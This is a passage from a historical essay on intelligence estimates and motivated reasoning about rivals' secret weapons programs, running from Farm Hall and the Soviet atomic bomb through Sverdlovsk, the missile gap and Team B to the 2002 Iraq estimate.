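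A fuller BBC bulletin at nine o'clock convinced the German scientists held at Farm Hall that the atomic bomb was real, and they began discussing why Germany had failed to build one. Horst Korsching said the Americans had cooperated on a scale impossible in Germany, where each group called the others unimportant. The Atomic Archive's *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall* records that Walther Gerlach, who had supervised the work, shouted that this was untrue of the uranium group. Paul Harteck said they could never have employed 56,000 workers. Heisenberg thought they would not have had "the moral courage" in 1942 to ask the government for 120,000.

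Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker offered a more flattering explanation. In a passage published by the American Institute of Physics, he said that the physicists had not wanted to build the bomb "on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had wanted Germany to win. Hahn answered that he did not believe this, though he was thankful that they had failed. Weizsäcker's account protected their reputations by presenting them as able to build the bomb but too principled to do it. Some of them may well have had mixed feelings. But a refusal on principle fits poorly with Heisenberg's remark about courage and with what the physicists told Speer, which both suggest that they thought the task was too large.

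The German scientists' disbelief before Hiroshima fails the first question of the three-part test, because nothing in these records shows that they had credible evidence of the American program. On the evening of August 6 they had a brief news report, and much of their professional pride was at stake. Heisenberg invented an excuse for dismissing the report but gave it up within hours. Their motivated reasoning about their own past lasted longer. The New York Review of Books points out that what German scientists wrote long afterward could have been self-serving. The recordings show one of them beginning such an account that same night and a colleague refusing to believe it.

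### American forecasts of the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who directed the American bomb project, told officials in 1945 that he expected the Soviet Union to need about twenty years to build a bomb. He believed that the United States and Britain had secured most of the world's good uranium ore, and he thought little of Soviet industry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw American wartime research, expected three or four years, so Groves had a more alarming forecast available from people who knew the project well. He also had a stake in predicting a long American monopoly, because a short one would mean that the effort he had organized to buy up the ore had failed. His forecast looks more like motivated reasoning than Cherwell's error does, but a low opinion of Soviet industry could also have produced it.

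The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was less complacent. In 1948 and 1949 its analysts called mid-1950 the earliest remotely possible date for a first Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, available from the Atomic Archive, admits that earlier estimates of Soviet uranium had been too low. More reassuringly, it also reports that the Soviet leadership had been seriously worried by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. According to a covering memo held by the National Security Archive, the analysts had assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably fast, because military planners wanted to be safe.

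The first Soviet bomb exploded on August 29, 1949. The analysts had tried to err on the side of alarm but still predicted it too late, partly because they projected Soviet progress from American, British and Canadian experience. The United States had needed about three years from setting up the Manhattan Project to its first test. The date the analysts considered most probable was almost eight years after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union took four. Soviet scientists had stolen designs and knew that a bomb would work, so they did not have to repeat the whole American effort. Jones thought that knowing a bomb would work helped them about as much as anything a spy could have supplied, because nobody could stop the work by claiming that it was impossible.

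The estimates do not show that anyone wanted to stay ignorant. The analysts did not yet know how far Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. According to the National Security Archive, they also neglected the nuclear question because they were absorbed in Soviet intentions generally. Officials elsewhere in the government prepared for the possibility that the estimates were wrong. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission pressed for a way to detect foreign tests, and an interim network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, four years before the estimates' most probable date for a Soviet bomb. A government that wanted to avoid bad news would have had little reason to build such a network.

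On September 3 an American weather plane flying over the northern Pacific collected radioactive debris from the test. Truman announced on September 23 that there had been an "atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union, avoiding the word "bomb". According to History News Network, the White House wanted to forestall a triumphant Soviet announcement. The announcement shocked Soviet leaders, who had not known that the United States could detect a test. They had wanted secrecy to avoid provoking a faster American program, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

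Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the agency's forecast of the Soviet bomb was off by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the date his analysts had called remotely possible. The forecast was off by almost four years if counted from the date they considered most probable. The agency dissolved the office responsible in late 1950, and Steury writes in *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb* that this forecast was the main specific complaint against the office.

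In January 1953, days after leaving office, Truman reportedly told an interviewer that he was still not convinced the Soviet Union had a working atomic bomb. By then the United States had detected two more Soviet tests, and the evidence was as good as it could be without a sample of the weapon. Truman had also rested part of his defense policy on American nuclear superiority. But as president he had acted as though the Soviet bomb was real, so his remark is a poor example of willful ignorance in office.

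### Beria and the spies' reports

Moscow had faced the same problem eight years earlier, with much better sources. In 1941 Soviet intelligence learned that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet officials had until then assumed nobody could build one in the foreseeable future. The news came during the German invasion, when the Soviet Union needed its money and engineers elsewhere.

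Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, thought the reports were probably a ploy to draw the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* describes how material from John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow, and later from a source inside the British project reduced his doubts but did not end them. After the government decided in 1942 to explore building a bomb, Beria told the scientists that if the material was a deception, "down you all go into the cellars!"

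Beria's hoax theory was more plausible than Cherwell's. A fake rocket at Peenemünde would have attracted bombs to a valuable site, but a fake bomb program would have harmed Britain and the United States very little and the Soviet Union a great deal. Sandys had been able to ask what the deceiver stood to lose, but that would not have settled the question for Beria, who needed someone to check the physics. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, received briefings from the secret reports and could compare them with his own team's results.

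Beria meets two parts of the three-part test. He had credible evidence, and he had a reason to wish it false because acting on it would divert resources during an invasion. But he was not selectively skeptical. PBS describes him as distrusting both the spies' information and what his own scientists told him. When they showed him their first working reactor, with the instrument's needle off the scale, he asked, "Is that all?" He also kept collecting intelligence, and in November 1945 he reported to Stalin on an attempt to get information from the Danish physicist Niels Bohr (Beria, 1945, *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*).

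Soviet leaders came closer to denying the bomb's importance. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, thought atomic bombs would matter relatively little in a full-scale war. Yet they spent on the bomb as if it were important. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stalin put Beria in charge of the project on August 7, 1945, the day after Hiroshima. Two months later Beria had a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb for his scientists to copy.

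Beria's suspicion also had some merit, because even genuine stolen documents can be wrong. Spies may later have misdirected Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb by honestly reporting American designs that turned out not to work.

### Doubts that evidence could correct

An expert who reasons from a failed or costly design can usually name the assumption on which the conclusion depends. For Cherwell it was the weight of the rocket, and for Heisenberg the amount of uranium-235. If that assumption turns out to be wrong, an honest doubter should reconsider, but a wishful one is more likely to look for another reason to keep the conclusion. By this standard, Heisenberg did well on the night of the Hiroshima bombing, and Cherwell did less well in October 1943.

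Cherwell needed a fact about the fuel, which the ministers could have used to judge which reports to trust. More reports like those London already had would not have helped him, because agents and prisoners had suggested warheads of anything from a quarter of a ton to ten tons. Similarly, the CIA's analysts would probably have shortened their forecast if they had known what Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union, but he did not confess until January 1950, too late to help them.

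Better evidence would have made less difference to the vice-chiefs in September 1944, who already had the rocket's range, or to Truman in 1953. Better evidence also did little to change American opinion of Soviet science. After the 1949 test, many American officials and scientists preferred explanations that left out Soviet ability. Spying was easy to settle for because it was convenient and partly true. In August 1953, only nine months after the first American thermonuclear test, the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* says the timing shocked the United States again.

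## Cold War programs known and left unanswered

Cherwell and Heisenberg doubted that an enemy weapon existed, but declassified records show that officials in several Cold War cases had few doubts about a secret program and still said or did little about it.

### Russian voices over Korea

American intelligence made an ordinary mistake early in the Korean War. A briefing paper of October 12, 1950, prepared for President Truman's trip to Wake Island, reported no sign that Moscow intended to intervene directly. Lineer (1993), in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, a US Army master's thesis, points out that the Soviet Union was then deploying fighter units to Manchuria. Those units entered combat in November.

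On March 30, 1951, the CIA (1951) passed on an Air Force finding that Soviet pilots were flying against United Nations planes. American listeners had intercepted urgent conversations in excellent Russian between aircraft and ground controllers. The agency had long suspected Soviet participation and called this the "first acceptable evidence" of it. It believed the planes belonged to the Soviet 9th Air Army. It expected Moscow to do no more than protect Chinese and North Korean supply lines, and that prediction was largely correct.

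The State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, an intelligence estimate of July 30, 1952, reported signs of a "de facto air war" between Soviet airmen and UN forces over North Korea. So many Soviet pilots were flying that analysts could not tell whether the Chinese pilots were improving. According to Winter-Levy, the CIA estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were physically involved in the war. A Soviet general later put the strength of the air corps at 26,000, close to the CIA's figure.

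Moscow tried to hide its pilots' part in the Korean War. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* (1991) describes Soviet pilots carrying tablets with Korean radio messages spelled out in Russian letters, but this system broke down in combat. Their commanders forbade them to fly over the Yellow Sea or enemy-held territory, where UN forces might capture them. One lieutenant, Yevgeny Stelmakh, came down behind UN lines in May 1951 and shot himself.

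### Why Washington kept Moscow's secret

Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning at the time, later explained the American silence. In a magazine article reproduced by Korean War Educator, he said that "the American public would demand retaliation" and that the government did not want war with the Soviets. The historian Kathryn Weathersby gives the same explanation in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*. Nitze was speaking long afterward, and avoiding a world war was a flattering motive to remember, but documents from the period support his account.

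Lineer found several of these documents in presidential archives. In January 1953 the Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated propaganda, proposed Russian-language broadcasts and leaflets to encourage defections. Officials rejected this because people could infer from it that Americans were fighting Soviet forces. That spring, returning American prisoners described Soviet pilots taking off daily from an airfield a few hundred yards from their barracks, and the government classified their accounts. The three options that Lineer says Truman might have considered (disclosure, doing nothing and active concealment) are his own reconstruction.

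The secrecy was never complete. In April 1953 the UN Command offered cash to pilots who defected with their MiG fighters, and American bombers dropped leaflets on several Soviet regiments. In September, two months after the armistice, the commander of the US Fifth Air Force told reporters that whole formations of Russian-manned jets had fought his own, according to the news report *Soviet Pilots in Korea*. A general could say this more safely after the fighting ended, which fits Nitze's explanation that officials feared a wider war. That fear explains less well why officials were still trying to limit publicity about the Soviet role in November.

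This was a nearly pure case of strategic silence. Officials described the Soviet role plainly in private and kept collecting intelligence. The Air Force also changed its tactics, moving its B-29 bombers to night raids after heavy losses in October 1951. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson treats the episode as "tacit collusion" between rivals. Nothing in the American records suggests that senior officials had persuaded themselves to disbelieve the intercepts.

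Silence may still have encouraged Moscow. In July 1952, analysts thought the Soviet leadership almost certainly believed it could send more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria without serious risk of a wider war. They also thought it saw a grave risk of global war in sending them over UN-held territory. Washington's restraint had therefore made one kind of intervention look safe, but not every kind. The silence also affected historians, some of whom, Lineer notes, minimized the Soviet role for decades, partly because they had no public evidence of it.

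### The anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first brief report that October. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how American analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepts from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. The CIA had thought the evidence insufficient in October 1979. In 1980 it called the case for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling".

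A leak from a weapons plant would have meant that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which it and the United States had both signed. When the US government raised the matter in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. That explanation had some basis, since anthrax occurred naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones.

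Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, was the best-known scientist to accept the Soviet explanation. The CIA had asked him to examine the evidence. He distrusted its sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk reported nothing unusual there. In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data at meetings in three American cities, and he called the meat explanation "completely plausible". *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988) informed the CIA's deputy director about the presentations. Intelligence officials remained unconvinced. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

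Other scientists accepted that spores might have escaped but suggested they came from defensive research, which the convention allowed. That would have made the accident much less important.

Meselson had evidence available and something to lose, since a large Soviet violation would discredit a treaty he had worked for. He was also more skeptical of second-hand reports from Soviet doctors than of official presentations from a government that refused to let anyone investigate. But he had reasons to distrust the American intelligence agencies, which had supported the "Yellow Rain" accusations he helped to discredit. They also had to explain the Sverdlovsk deaths with two causes, inhaled spores for the early ones and contaminated meat for the later ones, because they assumed that inhaled anthrax makes people ill within days. Studies from the 1950s, rediscovered later, showed that it can take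 weeks.

He also kept asking for an investigation, and in June 1992 he led one. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* recounts that local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, which showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994). Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility, and livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction. Motivated reasoning may have influenced his earlier view, but someone determined to stay ignorant probably wouldn't have gone to Sverdlovsk to collect the evidence against it.

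Experts continued to disagree about how important the leak was. Meselson's team estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, an amount small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons experts thought the amount must have been pounds, and one of them said they had "hooted" at Meselson's figure. Former workers in the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter at a plant producing anthrax.

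### A defector and a private protest

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He told British officials that his institute belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that developed biological weapons, and that its scientists were working on antibiotic-resistant plague. Britain shared this information with the United States. The two governments now had an insider's account of a program they had judged from satellite pictures, intercepts and rumors.

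They kept the account secret. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors jointly protested in Moscow, and in June President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher each raised the subject privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. Soviet officials denied having an offensive program but agreed to visits. In January 1991 a joint team inspected four Biopreparat sites, where the hosts concealed what they could.

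The strength of the evidence therefore did not determine how openly the United States discussed Soviet biological weapons. Washington publicized Sverdlovsk in 1980, when its case was circumstantial and relations were poor after the invasion of Afghanistan. It kept Pasechnik's testimony private in 1990, when it had a witness but was negotiating with Gorbachev over German unification and arms reductions. Annual American reports continued to list the Soviet Union as violating the convention, but the government withheld the facts that would have made the charge hard to dismiss.

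Bush and Thatcher had a reasonable case for keeping the matter private. A public scandal could have strengthened Gorbachev's opponents in the army and security services, who ran much of the program, and private pressure got inspectors into buildings that had stayed closed through a decade of accusations. But it did not produce an admission, which came only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russian President Boris Yeltsin told Bush in February 1992 that the accusations were true. In April he issued a decree promising to obey the convention, and in May he said publicly that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

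Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Asked why he had kept quiet for so long, he answered, "First, nobody asked me about it." He said that the head of the KGB had arranged for the production facilities to be scrapped and that Yeltsin had believed this was done, but that the laboratories had moved elsewhere. The Russian military never fully accepted his admission. In 1998 a general told an interviewer that he had used a computer to compare three explanations, and that sabotage intended to discredit the institute had scored highest.

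The program turned out to be larger than Reagan's officials had claimed. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the Soviet effort had employed about 60,000 people at its height. Wampler and Blanton put the wartime production capacity of a single plant, built at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan after the 1979 Sverdlovsk accident, at 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Analysts who had argued over whether grams or pounds escaped at Sverdlovsk had been examining a very small part of the program.

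### Two secrets kept for friends

The United States also kept quiet about the nuclear programs of Israel and Pakistan. It did so to protect a partnership, not to avoid confronting a rival, so these cases offer little evidence of how leaders respond to an enemy's weapons. But they do show how a government can arrange to avoid responding to something it knows about.

American inspectors visited Israel's reactor at Dimona about once a year during the 1960s, on short tours that their hosts controlled. By 1969, senior officials believed that Israel either had a bomb or could soon assemble one. Some in the Pentagon wanted to withhold Phantom fighter jets until Israel gave assurances. In July, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon that America's minimum interest might be to keep Israel's possession of the bomb from becoming an established international fact.

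Nixon met Israeli Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on September 26, 1969. No public record of the conversation exists, so historians have reconstructed the terms of their understanding from later documents and behavior. Israel would not test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one. The United States would stop pressing Israel to sign the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and the Dimona visits ended.

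The inspections of Israel's nuclear program had been revealing little, and American agencies kept studying it by other means after the visits ended. Ending them was therefore not a choice to remain ignorant, though ending inspections normally looks like one. In a secret 1974 estimate, the agencies wrote that they believed Israel had already produced nuclear weapons. Nixon had accepted Israel's bomb and wanted to avoid the consequences of saying so, which might have included Arab demands for a Soviet nuclear guarantee. This created an exception to the Non-Proliferation Treaty that other governments have complained about ever since.

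Pakistan's program was harder to ignore publicly because the Pressler Amendment, which Congress passed in 1985, allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Pakistan was also the main route for American weapons to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. President Reagan signed the certifications through 1988, and President George H. W. Bush signed one in 1989. In 1987, Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, told Time magazine that his country could build a bomb whenever it wished.

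The certifications depended on the word "possess". Reagan stressed in his letters to Congress that the legal test was whether Pakistan had a device, not whether it could make one. A country that keeps finished components in separate rooms arguably has no device, so the certifications may have been literally true. Officials knew how close Pakistan was, but the narrow legal definition let them deny that this knowledge mattered.

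People who described the program too frankly may also have faced pressure. Richard Barlow, an intelligence analyst, lost his Pentagon post in 1989 after objecting that officials were misleading Congress about Pakistan's ability to deliver a bomb by aircraft. He said he lost the post in retaliation, which the Pentagon denied. If he was right, someone was treating unwelcome evidence differently from welcome evidence, and the people left ignorant were the legislators who relied on official testimony.

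In October 1990 Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, and most aid stopped. Critics pointed out that the Soviet army had left Afghanistan by then and Washington needed Pakistan less. But the last Soviet troops had left in February 1989, eight months before Bush signed his only certification, and American officials believed that Pakistan had taken further steps toward a weapon in 1990. The evidence about Pakistan's program and Washington's incentive to overlook it changed at about the same time, so the date of the refusal can't show which mattered more.

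### When Washington accused Moscow in public

The Reagan administration was much less discreet about the Soviet Union. In January 1984 it told Congress in a report that Moscow had violated or probably violated several agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Fred Iklé, who had asked in 1961 what would follow the detection of a violation, was by then a senior Pentagon official.

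Two senators, James McClure and Joseph Biden, were already arguing over some of the charges, according to an article by their colleague Malcolm Wallop in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library file. Their dispute was over SALT II, a 1979 treaty on long-range weapons that the Senate never ratified. The treaty let each side develop one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can carry) differed by more than 5 percent from those of existing missiles. But neither side could call the difference a violation until after the twelfth test flight.

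McClure said the Soviet Union was testing two new missile types, one of which differed from anything similar by more than 200 percent in throw-weight and more than two meters in length. Biden replied that there had been only three tests. Wallop thought Biden had the better technical point but that McClure's was stronger on substance, since more flights would not change the missile's size. He complained that both men were arguing about the treaty instead of asking what the missiles could do.

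His complaint applies to Pakistan as well. A legal threshold clearly obliges officials to act once a rival or partner crosses it, but it gives them a respectable reason to wait until then. In the missile case, they could have waited through eleven test flights of a weapon whose dimensions they already knew.

Accusing the Soviet Union publicly did less diplomatic damage than a cautious leader might have feared. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union later agreed to destroy the forbidden radar near Krasnoyarsk. But the accusations did not stop the biological program, which continued to expand. Washington was also slow to act, staying within the SALT II limits until late 1986 while accusing Moscow of breaking them.

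Reagan had campaigned against SALT II and wanted a larger defense budget, so he welcomed evidence of Soviet cheating, and his frankness about it does not prove that he judged it fairly. Of his administration's two main charges about biological and toxin weapons, the one about Sverdlovsk was correct and understated, while the one about Yellow Rain never found adequate support.

### The cases compared

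The costs are the least certain entries in the table, because nobody knows what would have happened if Truman had told the public about the Soviet pilots or Bush had published Pasechnik's account.

| Case | What was known | Who knew | What they said publicly | What they did | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet pilots in Korea, 1951–53 | Soviet units were fighting American aircraft | Truman, Eisenhower, intelligence agencies, many airmen | Very little until after the armistice | Changed air tactics and kept the war limited | Voters judged the war without a central fact |
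| Sverdlovsk, 1980–88 | Anthrax had probably leaked from a weapons site | US intelligence and senior officials | Accused Moscow openly | Demanded explanations but imposed little penalty | The program continued to grow |
| Soviet biological program, 1989–92 | An insider had described a large illegal program | A small circle in London and Washington | Repeated the general charge but withheld the details | Protested privately and inspected four sites | More than two years without an admission |
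| Israel (a friend), from 1969 | Israel had a bomb or was close to one | Nixon, Kissinger and a few senior officials | Nothing | Ended inspections and pressure to sign the treaty | A lasting exception to nonproliferation rules |
| Pakistan (a friend), 1985–90 | Pakistan could build a bomb, or nearly could | Presidents, intelligence agencies, some legislators | Certified that it possessed no device | Continued aid until October 1990 | Congress received a misleading picture, and the program advanced |
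| Arms treaty disputes, 1983–89 | Some violations were clear and others arguable | The administration and Congress | Accused Moscow in detail | Pressed for compliance and kept negotiating | Weak charges made sound ones easier to doubt |

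## Old forecasts checked against outcomes

Measuring how often governments underestimate a rival requires a reliable count of what the rival later built and a full series of forecasts, not just well-known mistakes such as the one over the Bismarck. Soviet missiles and bombers are a good case for this because American officials predicted their numbers every year and, from the early 1960s, could count them by satellite.

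### Fifty-one predictions

By the early 1970s, many American scientists and arms control advocates believed that the Pentagon routinely exaggerated future Soviet forces and that these exaggerations drove the arms race. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the claim of routine exaggeration. He searched the defense secretary's annual reports to Congress from 1962 to 1972 for every long-term prediction of how many strategic missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy. He found 51 whose target dates had passed by mid-1972. Each gave a high and a low figure, which he compared with the official count made afterward. He left out short-term predictions that mostly concerned launchers already under construction.

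The midpoint of each forecast range was too low in 49 of the 51 predictions. Even the high figure was too low in 42, and the actual number never fell below the low figure. For intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), the midpoint averaged 67 percent of the eventual number. The forecasters were less accurate than that average suggests, because many of the missiles in each total already existed or were under construction when they made the prediction. If only later additions count, the Soviet Union built about three times as many ICBMs as the midpoints implied, and twice as many submarine missiles.

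The 51 predictions came from one office, covered overlapping years and concerned only four kinds of weapon. They were therefore not independent tests, and a single unexpected buildup could make many of them wrong at once. They are strong evidence of a long run of underestimates in the 1960s but weak evidence of how often governments underestimate rivals in general.

Wohlstetter had taken a side in this dispute by testifying for missile defense in 1969. But Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* found the same error in different documents, the secret National Intelligence Estimates that American agencies write jointly. Garthoff had worked on such estimates at the CIA and later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow. In October 1964 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970. Air Force intelligence, usually the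 most alarmed, predicted 600 to 900, but the actual number was 1,371.

Wohlstetter offered two main explanations. Officials were overcorrecting for the "missile gap", an embarrassing exaggeration from a few years earlier. Many American strategists also thought a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities were enough to deter an attack, and they assumed that Soviet leaders agreed. When the Soviet force grew past that level, the strategists decided that Moscow wanted only to catch up. When construction paused, perhaps because of bad weather or the arrival of a new model, they took it as a sign that the program was ending.

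Robert McNamara, the defense secretary until 1968, did benefit from low forecasts, which helped him resist the armed services' requests for money. In January 1964 he warned Congress that recent forecasts had been too high, but the forecast he gave then for 1967 turned out to be 120 missile silos too low at its midpoint. The Air Force had an interest in high forecasts, yet it also moved toward the official one. It accepted that forecast almost entirely in the autumn of 1967, just after the number of Soviet ICBM launchers had risen from 340 to 720 in a year. A shared false assumption explains this agreement better than willful ignorance does.

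### Objections to the years and the weapons

The series begins just after the missile gap, so it leaves out the best-known overestimate of the Cold War. It also covers only the number of offensive weapons. George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser, criticized Wohlstetter by name in The New York Review of Books in 1979, arguing that the Soviet threat had seldom exceeded the government's worst case.

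Much of Kistiakowsky's evidence concerned missile defense. In the 1960s, Pentagon officials warned that the Soviet Union was building a vast system to shoot down American missiles, and used this to justify putting several separately aimed warheads on each missile. The most widespread of the suspicious installations turned out to be designed to shoot down aircraft. Garthoff reports that intelligence estimates raised the possibility of up to 7,000 Soviet interceptor launchers. The two countries later agreed to a limit of 100, which changed the outcome, so the forecast can't be scored fairly. Kistiakowsky conceded that American intelligence had significantly underestimated the ICBM buildup for several years, so Wohlstetter was largely right about ICBMs and Kistiakowsky about missile defense.

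Two arms control advocates, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, complained that the theory that the Soviet threat was "invariably" exaggerated was a straw man. Wohlstetter replied by quoting Stone, who had written that the Pentagon "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". Other analysts accepted that the forecasts were too low but thought they had improved with time. In a 1976 essay reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, Wohlstetter showed how this impression could arise. If a forecaster predicts ten new missiles every year and the rival always builds 100, the first forecast is a tenth of the true figure. By the tenth year the rival already has 900 missiles, so the forecaster predicts a total of 910 and appears to be 91 percent right, although the forecast of new missiles is still only a tenth of the true number. The real forecasts of yearly ICBM additions fell short by an average of 80 silos,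 and the shortfall tended to grow.

Les Aspin, a congressman who chaired an intelligence oversight subcommittee, made a broader and rougher check in *Debate Over U.S. Strategy A Mixed Record* (1980). He compared forecasts of eight Soviet weapons developments, from the first atomic bomb to the more accurate missiles of the 1970s, with what happened. He found overestimates, underestimates and at least two forecasts close to the truth, and he attributed few of the mistakes to errors in gathering intelligence.

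### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Garthoff's figures show that in the 1950s American agencies greatly overestimated the number of Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, while greatly underestimating the number aimed at Europe and Asia.

| Date of forecast | Weapon | Forecast | Actual Soviet force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–57 | Heavy bombers | 700–800 | Never more than 150, plus about 50 tankers |
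| 1954–57 | Medium bombers | About 700 by 1958 | More than twice as many by 1960 |
| December 1957 | ICBMs | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| February 1960 | Launchers for shorter-range missiles | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth | 709 by mid-1964 |
| December 1960 (Air Force only) | ICBMs | Up to 1,200 by mid-1965 | 209 |

The Air Force supplied the figures for Soviet heavy bombers, and the CIA at first accepted them. The figures caused a public outcry over a "bomber gap". U-2 spy planes then photographed Soviet aircraft factories, and by 1958 the CIA had used the pictures to lower the estimate.

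The missile gap forecasts followed two Soviet launches that surprised the agencies. Until early 1957 the agencies expected the first operational Soviet ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In August the Soviet Union tested an ICBM, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The agencies moved the date up to 1958 or 1959 and predicted a rapid buildup. The Soviets then paused missile testing for a long time in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, the Army and the Navy suspected technical trouble, but the Air Force thought the tests had stopped because the missile worked and deployment was under way. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that Moscow had deployed only a handful of its clumsy first model. It was waiting for a better one.

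The Air Force stood to gain from both alarms because it flew America's bombers and ran most of its long-range missiles. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and made lower estimates, which were closer to the truth but served their own interests just as well. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also benefited for a time and encouraged the belief that he had more missiles than he did.

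### Team B

The underestimates of the 1960s helped produce the next round of exaggeration. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, and hard-liners on the president's intelligence advisory board thought the official estimates were complacent. They proposed that outsiders study the same secret data. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel on Soviet objectives, known as Team B.

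The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reproduces the panel's mandate to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested. Nobody appointed a second panel to argue that the estimates overstated those aims.

Garthoff judges that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235. Team B predicted a mobile missile defense system that never appeared. It denied that the civilian economy was restraining Soviet strategic forces, just as Soviet leaders were slowing the growth of military spending. American intelligence had found no sign of a new Soviet method of detecting submarines without sound, and Team B considered even the lack of evidence ominous.

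By the reversed three-part test, this was probably motivated threat inflation. Reassuring evidence was available, and some of the exercise's backers were organizing a campaign against détente and arms control. Team B also set a standard that reassuring evidence could hardly meet, since it treated even a lack of evidence as a bad sign. Garthoff's career in arms control gave him reason to dislike the panel, but anyone can check the bomber numbers.

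Team B's conclusions soon leaked to the press but had little direct effect on official estimates, which became too high anyway. From 1978 through 1985, even the lowest forecast of Soviet warheads exceeded the number deployed. The agencies also overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles after unexpectedly good tests in 1977 and 1978. This increased fears of a "window of vulnerability", a period when a surprise attack could destroy most American land-based missiles. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008) concluded that the window had never existed.

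Correcting these errors was politically awkward. In 1982 CIA analysts found that Soviet military spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, not the 4 to 5 percent that officials had been citing to justify a larger American budget. According to Garthoff, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other spokesmen stopped mentioning the subject. In 1986 the CIA's Soviet specialists tried to record a dissent from the official forecast of Soviet strategic forces. MacEachin's *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* recounts that they thought Mikhail Gorbachev could not revive the economy while paying for forces on that scale.

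### The estimate behind the Iraq war

In the October 2002 estimate used to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most agencies also judged that it had restarted its nuclear program. The estimate put the chemical stock at 100 tons or more, and possibly 500. After the invasion, American inspectors found no such stocks and concluded that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

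Some experts had doubted the nuclear claim beforehand. The CIA thought the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for ordinary rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the finding that Iraq had resumed its nuclear program. Analysts who believed Iraq had the weapons could explain missing evidence as successful concealment, much as Team B had done with submarine detection.

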